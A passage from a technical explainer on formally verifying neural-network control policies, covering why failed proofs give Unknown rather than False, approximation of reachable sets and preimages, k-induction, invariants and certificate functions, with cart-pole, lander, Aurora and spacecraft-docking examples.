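Let R be the set of states that the closed loop can really reach at a given step, B the over-approximation of R that the verifier has computed, and S the set of states that the property allows. The verifier has B and S, but not R. Three cases are possible:

- If B lies entirely inside S, the verdict is True. Every state in R is also in B, and therefore in S.
- If B and S have no state in common and R is not empty, the verdict is False. Any state in R is also in B, so it cannot be in S, and the path that reaches it violates the property.
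- If B contains states both inside and outside S, the verdict is Unknown. R might consist only of the states that B and S share, in which case the property holds, or it might be the whole of B, in which case the property fails. Since B and S are the same either way, no rule that uses only B and S can tell which is right.

The second case requires R to contain at least one state because an empty set satisfies every property. If a model's starting conditions contradict each other, no path exists, but a careless calculation may still produce a box outside S. Reporting False would then be wrong because no path violates the property.

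For a property such as "always within k steps", the verifier returns True only if the box at every step lies inside the safe set, and False if any box lies entirely outside it. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) gives an early example of a True verdict for a closed-loop system. The estimated reachable set did not overlap the unsafe region at any time from 0 to 10, which proved the system safe over that interval.

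The recurrent network shows all three outcomes. At step 3 its interval is [0, 3], so "z is at most 5" is True and "z is at least 4" is False. The False verdict is a proof, because the network always produces some value of z and no value in the interval reaches 4. "z is at least 1" is Unknown because the interval is too loose to exclude values of 1 or more, even though z is always 0 and every path violates the property.

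Tighter bounds would settle that last property, but they cannot help when some paths satisfy the property and others do not. For example, a gust might determine whether a lander's tilt at step 10 is 5 degrees or 20, when the limit is 12. Any over-approximation of the reachable tilts contains both values, so it cannot prove the violation, however tight it is. An over-approximation can certify a violation only when every behaviour in the region under analysis fails. Dividing the region can isolate a part where every behaviour fails.

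### One failing input, or all of them

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues give two definitions of a violation for a single decision and present them as two forms of the same problem. In both, X is a set of inputs, f is the policy and Y is the set of unsafe outputs:

- Under Definition 1, the policy violates the property exactly when some input x in X has an output f(x) in Y.
- Under Definition 2, the policy violates the property exactly when the over-approximated set of outputs lies entirely inside Y.

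These definitions are not equivalent. For example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead might have a policy that turns away for 99% of the sensor readings in X but drives forward for the rest. This is a violation under Definition 1 but not under Definition 2, because the set of possible outputs includes safe ones. Even if the verifier computed that set exactly, it would not change this result.

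Loose bounds widen the gap further. A policy could drive into the obstacle for every reading in X and still have no violation under Definition 2 if the over-approximation contained a single safe output that the policy never produces. Treating "no violation" as "safe" would then certify a policy that always fails.

If X is not empty and every output in the over-approximation is unsafe, then some real input has an unsafe output. Definition 2 is therefore a valid test for some violations, but "exactly when" should be "if". It becomes the three-way rule if we add that the policy is safe when the over-approximation contains no unsafe output, and that the answer is otherwise Unknown. The survey's discussion already allows for a third outcome, since it notes that bounds may be too coarse "to certify or refute a property".

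The survey also uses Y in two ways. In its definitions, Y is the set of unsafe outputs, but in its robot example, Y contains the desired outputs, where turning left or right scores higher than going forward. With that Y, a verifier following Definition 2 would report a violation exactly when it had proved that the robot always turns away. A user who copies the example into a tool should first check which meaning the tool uses.

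Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, correctly draw the same distinction for a closed loop. They work backwards from a target set and define two sets of earlier states. The "must" set contains the states from which the system will be in the target after t steps, whatever disturbances occur. The "may" set contains the states from which at least one sequence of disturbances puts the system in the target after t steps. A lander that would crash in a gust but land safely in calm air is in the "may" set for crashing, but not in the "must" set. In a deterministic loop, the two sets are identical.

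The set a verifier needs depends on what it is trying to prove. To prove that the lander never crashes, it over-approximates the "may" set, which then includes every state that may lead to a crash, and checks that no starting state is in it. To prove that the lander reaches its pad, it needs an under-approximation of the "must" set, which contains only states from which arrival is certain. An over-approximation might include states from which the lander can miss.

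### Under-approximation

An *under-approximation* of the reachable states contains only reachable states, but may not contain all of them. The simplest example is a batch of simulations, if the simulator matches the model exactly. One simulated crash proves that the policy can crash, but even a million safe landings don't show what happens on the paths that weren't simulated.

The two kinds of approximation therefore support different verdicts. The table assumes that neither set is empty.

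| Where the computed set lies | Verdict from an over-approximation | Verdict from an under-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| entirely inside the safe set | True | Unknown |
| partly inside and partly outside | Unknown | False |
| entirely outside the safe set | False | False |

An under-approximation of the reachable states cannot prove safety but, unlike an over-approximation, it can prove a violation that affects only some paths. Akinwande and colleagues compute whole regions rather than the isolated points that simulation gives. They present three algorithms for under-approximating backward sets: one designed for speed, one for precision, and one as a compromise between the two.

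### Finding the inputs that lead to an action

A verifier can also apply both kinds of approximation to a policy's inputs. The *preimage* of an action is the set of inputs for which the policy chooses that action, such as all the cart-pole states in which the policy pushes left. Zhang and colleagues compute preimages with the same linear bounds they use for outputs.

Their running example is a network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots from its position (x₁, x₂) on a 2-by-2 square. The network chooses lot 1 over lot 3 when the score for lot 1, minus the score for lot 3, is at least 0. Linear relaxation gives a lower and an upper bound on that difference for every position:

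0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 ≤ difference ≤ −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18

At (0.5, 0.5) the lower bound is 0.295, so lot 1 certainly scores higher. At (0.5, 1.5) the upper bound is −0.325, so lot 3 certainly scores higher. At (0.5, 1), on the border between the lots, the bounds are −0.205 and 0.175, so the comparison is undecided.

The positions where all the lower bounds are at least 0 form an under-approximation of the preimage, because the actual differences are at least 0 there too. The positions where all the upper bounds are at least 0 form an over-approximation. Even loose bounds on the output therefore give a region of inputs where the verifier has proved which action the policy takes. The tool then divides the square into smaller regions, computes tighter bounds on each, and joins the results.

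If the action is unsafe, every input in the under-approximation is a proved violation. This region gives an engineer far more information than a single counterexample, but it does not show that the inputs outside it are safe.

The survey reproduces results from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own sampling method, RF-ProVe, with PREMAP and an exact method. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and in Dubins rejoin a policy guides one aircraft into position near another.

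| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | exact enumeration | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
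| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

*Coverage* is the share of the preimage's volume that lies inside the regions a method returns. *Error* is the share of those regions' volume that lies outside the preimage. PREMAP has no error because it returns only inputs whose action it has proved. The coverage figures for the approximate methods are estimates from 10,000 random samples, because finding the preimage's exact volume requires too much computation.

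The percentages do not show how far each method could have gone. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues set a target coverage of 90% for VCAS and 75% for CartPole and LunarLander, and PREMAP stopped roughly when it reached those targets, at 90.8%, 75.5% and 75.1%. It fell short only on Dubins rejoin, with 78.7% against a target of 90%. An earlier version of the PREMAP paper, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), describes the coverage ratio as a measure of approximation quality and not of "formal verification guarantees".

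The survey describes the figures as coverage of the "unsafe preimage", which is wrong for at least two of the tasks. The CartPole preimage is the set of states in which the policy pushes left, within a region where the pole is leaning and moving left, and pushing left is the normal way to catch the pole. The LunarLander preimage is the set of states in which the policy fires the main engine during a descent, which is how the craft avoids a hard landing. The figures measure how well each method can map a policy's choices, not how much unsafe behaviour it has found.

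The exact method took almost 500 times as long as PREMAP on VCAS, whose networks have just 21 hidden neurons. The exact method divides the inputs into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The CartPole and LunarLander policies have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, which was too many for the exact method.

RF-ProVe is faster still on every task in the table because it does not prove anything about individual inputs. It uses decision trees to propose boxes, draws random samples from each box, and keeps the box only if every sample leads to the required action. With the paper's settings, a box needs 1,379 successful samples, which by the paper's analysis gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box's volume belongs to the preimage. This confidence applies to each box separately, and any given input in an accepted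 box could still lead to a different action.

Zhang and colleagues also computed over-approximations of the same preimages. The over-approximation had 1.04 times the volume of the preimage on VCAS and 1.25 times on CartPole. Every input outside it certainly leads to a different action. The under-approximations, computed in separate runs, covered 91% of the preimage on VCAS and 76% on CartPole. The band between the two sets therefore has about 13% of the preimage's volume on VCAS and 49% on CartPole. For an input in that band, the bounds do not establish which action the policy takes.

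## Why must a failed proof be reported as Unknown and not as False?

A verdict of False means that some path violates the property. An attempt to prove that every path satisfies the property can fail either because some path violates it or because the method is too weak to prove a property that holds. The failure alone does not show which is the case, so the verifier must report Unknown.

SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, which sets the rules of an annual competition for software verifiers, defines the two verdicts separately. FALSE means that "there exists a path that violates the specification", and the tool must supply a witness to the violation. UNKNOWN covers a tool that cannot decide, crashes, or runs out of time or memory, none of which shows that, for example, a lander will tilt too far.

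### Spurious counterexamples

A failed proof often produces an apparent violation. A solver working with an over-approximation can return values for the inputs, neurons and outputs that break the property. If those values satisfy the loosened constraints but not the network's real equations, they are a *spurious counterexample* and do not show a violation in the system itself. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls a violation reported from an over-approximation alone a possible "false alarm".

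For example, suppose the property is that z is at most 0.4 after one step of the small recurrent network from the previous section. The linear bounds allow y₁ to be as large as (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2, so the solver can set x₁ = x₂ = 0, y₁ = ½ and y₂ = 0. This makes z equal to ½, which violates the property. But for those inputs the real neuron outputs ReLU(0 − 0) = 0, so the real z is 0.

Running the network on the proposed input shows whether that input really violates the property. The verifier in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) always runs this check and reports a violation only if the real output is unsafe. Otherwise it treats the candidate's values as a "relaxation witness" and uses them to choose which neurons to model exactly. A candidate that fails the check does not prove the property, since some other input may still violate it.

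In a closed loop, a path can be spurious even if every step in it is real. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a verifier for learned policies that lets the user drop input fields that seem irrelevant. States that differ only in those fields merge into one. The simplified system can step from one merged state to another if any real state in the first can step to any real state in the second, so a path may enter a merged state at one real state and leave it from a different one. If whiRL 2.0 finds a spurious counterexample in the simplified system, it goes back to the original problem.

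Replaying a counterexample also supports False only for the version of the system that the engineer replays it on. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks from a verification competition into C code with 32-bit arithmetic and replayed the counterexamples that the competition's tools had found. For 2 of 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples broke the property in the C code.

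### Two algorithms for "always safe"

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gives an algorithm for the property "always in C", where C is a set of safe states. The algorithm computes every action the policy can take while its observations come from C. It then checks whether taking any of those actions from any state in C always leads to a state in C. The paper lists the algorithm's output as "True/False".

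The paper's soundness argument is that if the check succeeds, a system that starts in C can never leave it. This justifies only the verdict True. The paper gives no argument for False, which the algorithm returns whenever the check fails.

A system with four states shows what can go wrong:

- State 0 always goes to 1, and state 1 always goes to 0.
- State 2 can stay at 2 or go to 3.
- State 3 is the only bad state.
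- The system starts in state 0.

The system alternates between 0 and 1 forever, so it is always safe. But the safe set {0, 1, 2} is not closed, because state 2 can go to state 3. The algorithm therefore returns False for a property that holds. If the system started in state 2, the property would fail and the algorithm would also return False, because its check does not use the environment's starting state.

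This omission can also produce a wrong True. Suppose the system starts in state 2 and the property is "always in {0, 1}". The algorithm returns True because that set is closed, but the property fails at step 0. An implementation must check separately that every starting state is in C.

Taken literally, the published check can also produce wrong Falses because it combines every safe state with every action. Suppose a policy pushes a cart left on the right half of its track and right on the left half. The check would include a push to the right at the right-hand limit, and it would fail even though the policy never makes that push there.

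Hosseini and colleagues corrected the main problem in 2025 with an algorithm that can also return Unknown. It computes the states reachable from the start after one step, then two, and so on. It returns False if one of those states is unsafe, and True if it finds a suitable *inductive invariant*, a set that contains all the starting states and that no step leaves. If it reaches its depth limit without either result, it returns Unknown. In the four-state example, it reaches 1 after one step and 0 after two. Nothing new has appeared, so {0, 1} is an invariant and the verdict is True. (The published loop begins its safety check at step 1, so an implementation should check the starting states as well.)

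In their cart-pole experiments, the tool proved that one policy always keeps the pole's angle within 4.5 degrees, but it ran out of time on the looser limits of 6 and 18 degrees. Both of those properties follow from the one it had proved, so reporting either as False would have contradicted the tool's own proof.

### When bound propagation may not return False

Two remarks in the 2025 paper restrict the use of bound propagation, which encloses the reachable states in boxes. Under Remark 4, which concerns the "always" algorithm, "we have to return Unknown instead of False" because an unsafe state inside a box may be unreachable. This is slightly stricter than necessary, since a box entirely outside the safe set can still justify False.

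Remark 3 concerns the lasso search for "eventually". At each step, the search computes the states reachable by paths that have not yet met the goal. It returns False if this set overlaps the set from an earlier step. Boxes can overlap where the real sets do not, so the search "may wrongly return False" and is allowed only with exact solving.

Even with exact solving, the published search can still return False for a property that holds. Suppose a cart starts anywhere from 0 to 1 m to the right of the centre and moves 10 cm to the right at every step. The property is that the cart eventually passes 5 m, which it does within 51 steps on every path. The range of possible positions is 0 to 1 m at the start and 0.1 to 1.1 m after one step. Because these ranges overlap, the search immediately returns False.

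The overlap comes from different paths. One cart starts at 0.5 m, and another arrives there from 0.4 m, but no cart returns to a position it has left. The paper's argument that every overlap gives a real lasso is therefore wrong. A correct search must require a single path to visit the same state twice with the same policy memory.

### How verification tools report a failed proof

SymbiYosys, an open-source tool for checking digital circuits, can try to prove "always safe" using *k-induction*. The base case checks that the circuit stays safe for the first k steps after a reset. The induction step tries to show that any k safe steps in a row, starting from any state, lead to another safe step. According to YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs*, a failure in the base case is a real violation, while a failure in the induction step means only that the engine could not complete the proof. The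 trace from a failed induction step starts in an arbitrary state, which the circuit may never reach.

In ZipCPU's *induction exercise* (2018), the output for a design that passes the base case but fails induction ends with the line "DONE (UNKNOWN, rc=4)". The four-state system would get this result for every k, because it could stay in state 2 for as long as necessary and then move to state 3.

For learned policies, Amir and colleagues follow the same convention. If an induction counterexample does not begin in a starting state, whiRL 2.0 returns no verdict and tries a larger k. They applied the tool to Aurora, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One property they proved was that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if network conditions stay poor. The proof succeeded at k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. A tool that stopped at a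 smaller k and reported False would have rejected a controller that has the property.

MathWorks documents a function that checks whether a network classifies every input in a given range the same way. It returns "verified", "violated" or "unproven", where "unproven" means that the function cannot prove whether the network is robust.

### Is False the cautious answer?

An engineer might still prefer to report False, because holding back a good policy usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous one. Treating everything unproved as unsafe may therefore seem prudent.

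Caution about an unproved policy belongs in the rule for using the verdict. An engineer who releases a policy only when the verdict is True will hold it back when the verdict is Unknown or False. Relabelling Unknown as False adds no protection under this rule, and it hides whether the engineer should next repair the policy or improve the proof.

A wrong False can also be unsafe. To show that a lander can reach its pad, an engineer can refute the property "the lander never reaches the pad". If the refutation relies on a spurious path, the engineer will conclude that the lander can reach the pad when it may have no way to do so.

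*Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) gives an aircraft example with a similar risk. The example is a simplified landing-gear controller, inspired by a bug that Onderka and Ratschan found in a machine-code program. If the aircraft loses power while the gear is up, the controller restarts and soon enters a state from which it cannot lower the gear until someone switches it off and on again. The requirement is that every reachable state has *some* path to a state with the gear down. An analysis that included steps the controller cannot take could find a false path to lowering the gear, and so miss the fault.

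The SV-COMP scoring table in Beyer (2024), *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, gives 0 points for Unknown, 1 for a correct False and 2 for a correct True. It deducts 16 points for a wrong False and 32 for a wrong True, because a wrong True is more dangerous. A tool that guesses False whenever it cannot reach a verdict therefore loses points on average unless more than 94% of its guesses are right.

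A wrong False also misleads the people who train policies. If an engineer in the four-state example retrained the policy to act differently in state 2, this would fix nothing, because the system never reaches that state. It could even make the policy worse in states 0 and 1, since the same network weights determine what it does there.

They also inflate counts of violations. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with expected answers, and three of the tools reported violations that did not exist. CBMC reported 426 violations, of which 121 were wrong, so its total overstates the real violations it found by about 40%. For Pinaka, 82 of 153 were wrong. Missing definitions of mathematical functions seem to explain many of these errors. When the researchers supplied one library's code for those functions, almost all of both tools' wrong verdicts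 on programs that use them disappeared.

### Verdicts under a better analysis

Two sound verifiers cannot return opposite verdicts on the same system and property. If one returns True, the property holds, so a more precise analysis cannot find a real violation. A False is also final, but an Unknown can become True or False when the analysis improves. *Abstract Model Repair* (2015) states as a theorem for a three-valued form of CTL that a True or False verdict on a simplified model also holds for the original, while after an Unknown the original may either satisfy or violate the property.

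Reporting failed proofs as False would remove this stability. In the recurrent network, interval bounds cannot prove that z is at most 2 at step 3, but exact reasoning can. Switching from interval bounds to exact reasoning would therefore change the verdict from False to True for the same network.

A more detailed analysis can fail to prove something that a less detailed one proved. In an example, Onderka and Ratschan start with one abstract state that stands for every real state. Every real step leads back into it, so the analysis can prove that a next state always exists. They then split it into two abstract states, A and B. Some real states in A go to A and others go to B, so neither transition is guaranteed for all of A. A simple analysis that relies only on guaranteed transitions can no longer prove that a next state exists, and its answer changes from True to Unknown.

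The property is still true and the earlier proof is still valid, so a tool should keep the earlier verdict. Onderka and Ratschan avoid losing definite verdicts by splitting the system's inputs instead of its states. They prove that, if each refinement meets certain conditions, a property with a definite verdict before the refinement still has one afterwards.

### When two verdicts are enough

A verifier can safely return only True or False if its method is exact and always finishes on the problems it accepts. The exact method for bounded properties of piecewise-linear systems meets both conditions, so Hosseini and colleagues are right to give it only two outputs.

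Even an exact tool can return Unknown if it runs out of time. In one comparison, the exact tool RNSVerify and a newer tool each had 10,000 seconds per property to check 30 bounded lander properties. RNSVerify settled all 15 properties for steps 1 to 5 and timed out on all 15 for steps 6 to 10. The newer tool settled all 30, some as True and some as False, so the timeouts did not indicate which verdict was correct.

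## How can finite work settle a property about unlimited time?

A proof about infinitely many steps needs something finite that a verifier can check. This might be a loop that the system can repeat forever, a set of states that no step leaves, a pattern that holds over every k steps in a row, or a number that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Because the general problem is undecidable, the search for any of these can fail, and the verdict is then Unknown.

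| Technique | What the verifier looks for | Verdict if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| lasso search | a loop on which the goal never holds | "eventually" is False |
| inductive invariant | a safe set that contains every starting state and that no step leaves | "always" is True |
| k-induction | a proof that k safe states in a row lead to another safe one, or that k states in a row always include a good one | "always" or "always eventually" is True |
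| certificate function | a number, computed from the state, that moves in only one direction | "always", "eventually" or "until" is True |

Tools usually run a bounded search as well, which can refute "always" and prove "eventually".

### Lassos

To find a lasso that refutes "eventually", a solver makes a copy of the system's variables for each step, as in a bounded check. It then looks for a path on which the goal never holds and the last state, including the policy's memory, equals an earlier one. Suppose a lander returns to an earlier position and speed, but its policy counts steps in memory and starts its descent at step 100. The lander is not in a loop, because the policy will later act differently in the same place.

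The environment must also respond the same way on every pass, which the model always allows. If a lander hovers forever only when the same gusts repeat endlessly in the same order, it still fails "eventually lands", however unlikely that weather is.

If the search finds no lasso within its depth limit, the verdict is Unknown.

"Eventually" can also fail without a lasso. Suppose a cart starts 1 m from a post and halves the remaining distance at every step. It never reaches the post or returns to an earlier position, so a lasso search finds nothing at any depth. An invariant, the set of positions short of the post, settles this case. The set contains the starting position and no step leaves it, so "always short of the post" is True and "eventually at the post" is False.

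### Searching for an invariant from both ends

An inductive invariant proves "always safe" if all its states are safe. Checking a proposed invariant requires reasoning about only one time step, but finding one is difficult. The 2025 algorithm by Hosseini and colleagues searches for one in two ways at once.

The upward search expands from the initial states until a step adds no new states. The states found by then form the smallest possible invariant. The downward search starts from every state in the model, reachable or not, and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps and so on. Each of these sets lies within the previous one. If one of them contains only safe states, the system is safe from that step on wherever it started, and a bounded check of the earlier steps completes the proof.

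Each search can succeed where the other fails. Suppose a cart must stay within 1 m of the centre, and each step halves its distance from the centre.

- If the cart starts exactly 1 m out, the upward search finds ½ m, ¼ m, ⅛ m and so on. Every position is new, so the search never ends.
- On a track that extends 4 m each way, the downward search shrinks the range to 2 m after one step and 1 m after two. The property is then True, because the first two positions of the real path are also within the limit.

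In the four-state example from the previous section, only the upward search succeeds. The downward search fails because it includes state 2, which the system never reaches but from which it could wait any number of steps and then move to the bad state.

Enlarging the starting set can make the upward search easier. If the halving cart may start anywhere within 1 m of the centre, then after one step it is within ½ m, which is still inside the starting set, so the proof is finished. That proof also covers the cart that starts exactly 1 m out. Over-approximation can therefore help. A verifier may propose any safe box that contains the starting states, and if the over-approximated next states stay inside the box, the verdict True is sound.

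The printed algorithm can wrongly return True because it does not test the initial states. Suppose a cart starts 1.2 m from the centre, moves to 0.9 m and stays there. At step 2 the algorithm finds no new states and returns True for "always within 1 m", although the property failed at the start. Checking every initial state before the loop prevents this error.

### The cart-pole and pendulum experiments

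Hosseini and colleagues tested the invariant search on three recurrent cart-pole policies: one with a single layer of 16 neurons, one with a single layer of 32, and one with two layers of 16. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. The property requires the cart to always stay within one unit of the centre and the pole's angle never to exceed a limit, which was set to 4.5, 6, 9 or 18 degrees. The search could go to depth 9 and run for up to 10,000 seconds on each problem.

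- **One layer of 16:** False for all four angles, in less than 3 seconds each.
- **Two layers of 16:** True for all four angles, in 5 to 12 seconds each.
- **One layer of 32:** True for 4.5 degrees in 41 seconds, but timeouts at 6 and 18 degrees. At 9 degrees the run took 7,571 seconds, and the results table marks no invariant for it.

The last two policies have the same number of recurrent neurons, so size alone does not explain why one was much harder to verify. A tool that reused its 4.5-degree proof could have returned True for the other three angles without searching.

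The printed property requires only that θ ≤ ε, where θ is the pole's angle and ε is the limit, so a pole that falls in the negative direction still satisfies it. The paper's lander property avoids this problem by using |θ|.

Three of the True verdicts for the two-layer policy are also hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm. The table attributes the proofs for 4.5, 6 and 9 degrees to the downward search at depth 1, where the algorithm tests whether every state in the model is safe. That test should fail, because the paper gives the cart's position a range of −4.8 to 4.8 and the property requires it to stay between −1 and 1. One more step would not help, since a cart at rest at position 3 is still far outside the limit 0.02 seconds later. The implementation must have used a different test or a smaller set of states. The 18-degree proof came from the upward search and does not have this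 problem.

For the pendulum, the property is that the free end eventually rises to a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is the top. The four values of ε range from 0.15 to 0.01, so the pendulum must come within about 32 degrees of upright for the largest ε and about 8 degrees for the smallest. Each policy had one layer of 10 neurons, one layer of 20, or two layers of 10. The tool used lasso search to look for violations and bounded checks to look for proofs, to a depth of 20 and with the same time limit.

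Verifying the two-layer policy took 8,626 seconds at the loosest height limit and timed out at the other three. At the strictest limit, verification took 183 seconds for the 10-neuron policy and 6,012 seconds for the 20-neuron policy, so doubling the number of neurons made the run about 33 times as long. Hosseini and colleagues report that the 10-neuron policy performed worst at the task.

A False verdict in this experiment needs a further check. The pendulum starts from a range of positions, so the published lasso search could wrongly treat an overlap between two different paths as a loop, as it does with the drifting carts in the previous section.

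### k-induction

An invariant check tests whether one safe state can lead to an unsafe one. k-induction tests whether k safe states in a row can. The longer history can exclude states that the system never reaches. Suppose state 2 is safe but always leads to a bad state, and no state leads to state 2. The induction step fails with k = 1 because of state 2, but succeeds with k = 2 because no safe state can come before state 2. If the base case also succeeds, this proves "always safe".

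If state 2 can also lead to itself, as in the four-state example, the induction step fails for every k. A common remedy is to require the k states to be different. The proof is still valid, because the shortest route to a bad state never repeats a state. In the four-state example, this requirement rules out repeating state 2, and the proof succeeds at k = 2.

whiRL 2.0, the 2021 verifier by Amir and colleagues, alternates between a bounded search for violations and the induction step, raising k by one each time until one of them settles the property or time runs out.

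For liveness, the tool asks a different question: can the system pass through k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good?

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : each xᵢ₊₁ can follow xᵢ, and no xᵢ is good

If the solver rules out any sequence of k consecutive states without a good one, every path reaches a good state at least once in every k states. This proves "always eventually good" and adds a deadline. If the solver finds such a sequence, the property may still hold, because the next state might be good even when the sequence begins at a real starting state. A larger k may still give a proof, but a refutation needs a path that avoids good states forever, such as a lasso.

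Amir and colleagues used this query on Aurora, the internet controller from the previous section. Aurora's network has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. Its 30 inputs are three measurements of delay and congestion for each of the last ten decisions, and its single output raises or lowers the sending rate. Consecutive inputs share nine of their ten sets of measurements, and adding this fact to the query shrinks the search.

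An earlier version of the tool could find violations but could not prove either of two liveness properties. The new version proved both for infinite runs. It took a few seconds, at k = 2, to prove that Aurora eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent, and 4.5 hours, at k = 5, to prove the property for poor conditions.

Both proofs assume that the conditions persist, so they do not show how the network would respond to Aurora's decisions.

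A related safety property, that Aurora never lowers its rate under excellent conditions, is False, because earlier work had found cases in which it does. Amir and colleagues therefore used a binary search to find a limit on the size of the decrease. The verifier proves this limit for every input that counts as excellent conditions, so it applies at every step of every run without induction.

They also trained several copies of Aurora to similar scores and looked for poor conditions under which the copies failed to slow down. Failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest congestion readings for some copies, and on the absolute level for others. Policies with similar rewards can therefore need different invariants, and a proof for one cannot simply be reused for another.

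### A spacecraft that turns round late

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) applied k-induction to a harder liveness property. A policy fires the thrusters of a 12 kg spacecraft, and the property requires the spacecraft to eventually reach a square 0.7 m wide around another craft.

Showing directly that the craft docks within k steps would require too many copies of the network, so the verification checks for progress instead. Because the distance to the target can rise before it falls, the check is that after k steps either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount ε. Measuring distance as |x| + |y|, and speed in the same way, keeps the constraints piecewise-linear.

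The original policy had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In many regions, the verifier found a counterexample for every k it tried. In one counterexample, the craft starts about 0.7 m from the target, moves steadily away, and turns back only many steps later. This path breaks the progress condition but doesn't show that the craft never docks, so the verdict on docking was Unknown.

In response, the researchers cut each of the policy's hidden layers to 20 neurons, removed the speed readings from its inputs, and trained it from starting points within 5 m of the target instead of 150 m. They also changed the reward to use the same measure of distance as the proof. The new policy flew more directly. The verifier divided the positions within 25 m of the target along each axis into 71 regions and proved the progress condition in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less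 than 2 seconds each, but one near the target took over an hour.

Mandal and colleagues point out that this still does not prove that the craft will dock. It could move 1 cm closer while speeding up, then slow down while drifting 1 cm back, and repeat this forever. Both movements satisfy the progress condition, because the distance falls in the first and the speed falls in the second. A complete proof would also have to show that once a craft starts moving towards the target, it keeps getting closer.

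Even the weaker conclusion, that the craft moves towards the target at some point, requires proof that the craft never leaves the region the verifier checked. The argument assumes that the progress condition holds in every state, but the verifier checked it only within 25 m and at speeds up to 0.2 m/s along each axis.

The same team divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could step into the second. If the arrows formed no cycle and no path could leave the grid, the craft would have to reach the target. The graph contained cycles, and finer cells produced longer ones. The arrows in a cycle may start from different states within their cells, so the cycle does not establish a lasso, and this attempt also ended in Unknown.

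### Certificates

A *certificate function* assigns a number V(x) to every state x. The verifier needs only one step of the closed loop to check it, because the conditions compare V before and after that step. The conclusion covers all time, and the verifier doesn't need a copy of the policy for each step.

A *barrier function* V proves safety if V is below a threshold at every starting state, V is above it at every unsafe state, and no step takes V from below the threshold to above it. The states below the threshold then form an inductive invariant.

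A *ranking function* proves that a path reaches a goal. V has a lower limit γ and falls by at least ε at every step outside the goal. A path that starts at x₀ can therefore take at most

(V(x₀) − γ) / ε

steps to get there. The fixed amount ε is essential. The cart that halves its distance to a post gets closer at every step, but by less each time, and never arrives.

A *Lyapunov function* is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path. Engineers use it to show that a system settles towards that point. Under the usual conditions, this proves that the system enters any small region around the point, though it may never reach the point exactly.

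Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combined safety and arrival in one function for the docking task. It must satisfy three conditions, for some α > β and ε > 0:

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- If V(x) ≤ β and x is not in the goal, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

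V starts at β or below and keeps falling until the craft reaches the goal, so the craft cannot enter an unsafe state, where V would be at least α. If V also has a lower limit, it cannot fall forever, and the craft must arrive. This proves the LTL formula "(not unsafe) U (docked)". The paper's definition of the task requires safety at every step, or "always not unsafe", but this is not proved because the third condition does not apply once the craft is in the goal. The proof is enough if the task ends at docking, but a craft that has to hold its position afterwards needs another one.

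The deadline such a certificate gives can be extremely loose. The researchers used β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, and later set V to −10 in the goal. If V never goes below −10, the certificate guarantees docking within 110 million steps. In simulation, most of the networks they tried took 50 to 60 steps on average to dock.

### Training the certificate with the policy

The certificate was a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. Mandal and colleagues trained it together with the policy, then used the verifier Marabou to search for states that broke one of the conditions. They added points near each such state to the training data and repeated the process until Marabou found none.

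A state that breaks a condition refutes only the proposed certificate. The policy might still dock safely from there, and another certificate might prove it. So if training never produces a valid certificate, the verdict on the policy is Unknown. The policy also changes during training, so the final proof applies only to the retrained policy.

Plain certificates rarely worked. The researchers tried five square starting regions, the smallest reaching 1 m from the target in each direction and the largest 5 m. They made five attempts at each size, with a limit of 12 hours, and only one attempt succeeded, in the smallest region. They then fixed the values of V in the goal and the unsafe region in advance, so the network had to learn only the values in between. With this change, all five attempts succeeded at 2 m, in two hours on average, but none did beyond 3 m.

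Certificates can be chained to cover starting positions farther from the target. One policy and certificate handle a small region around the target. The next pair only has to bring the craft into the region that the first certificate covers, and so on outwards. A simple controller chooses which policy to use and switches when the craft enters the next region. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 m away in each direction after a little over 5.7 hours of training and verification. Each policy brings the craft to its goal region in finitely many steps, so the whole chain brings it to the target in finitely many steps too.

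### Proving that a safe action exists

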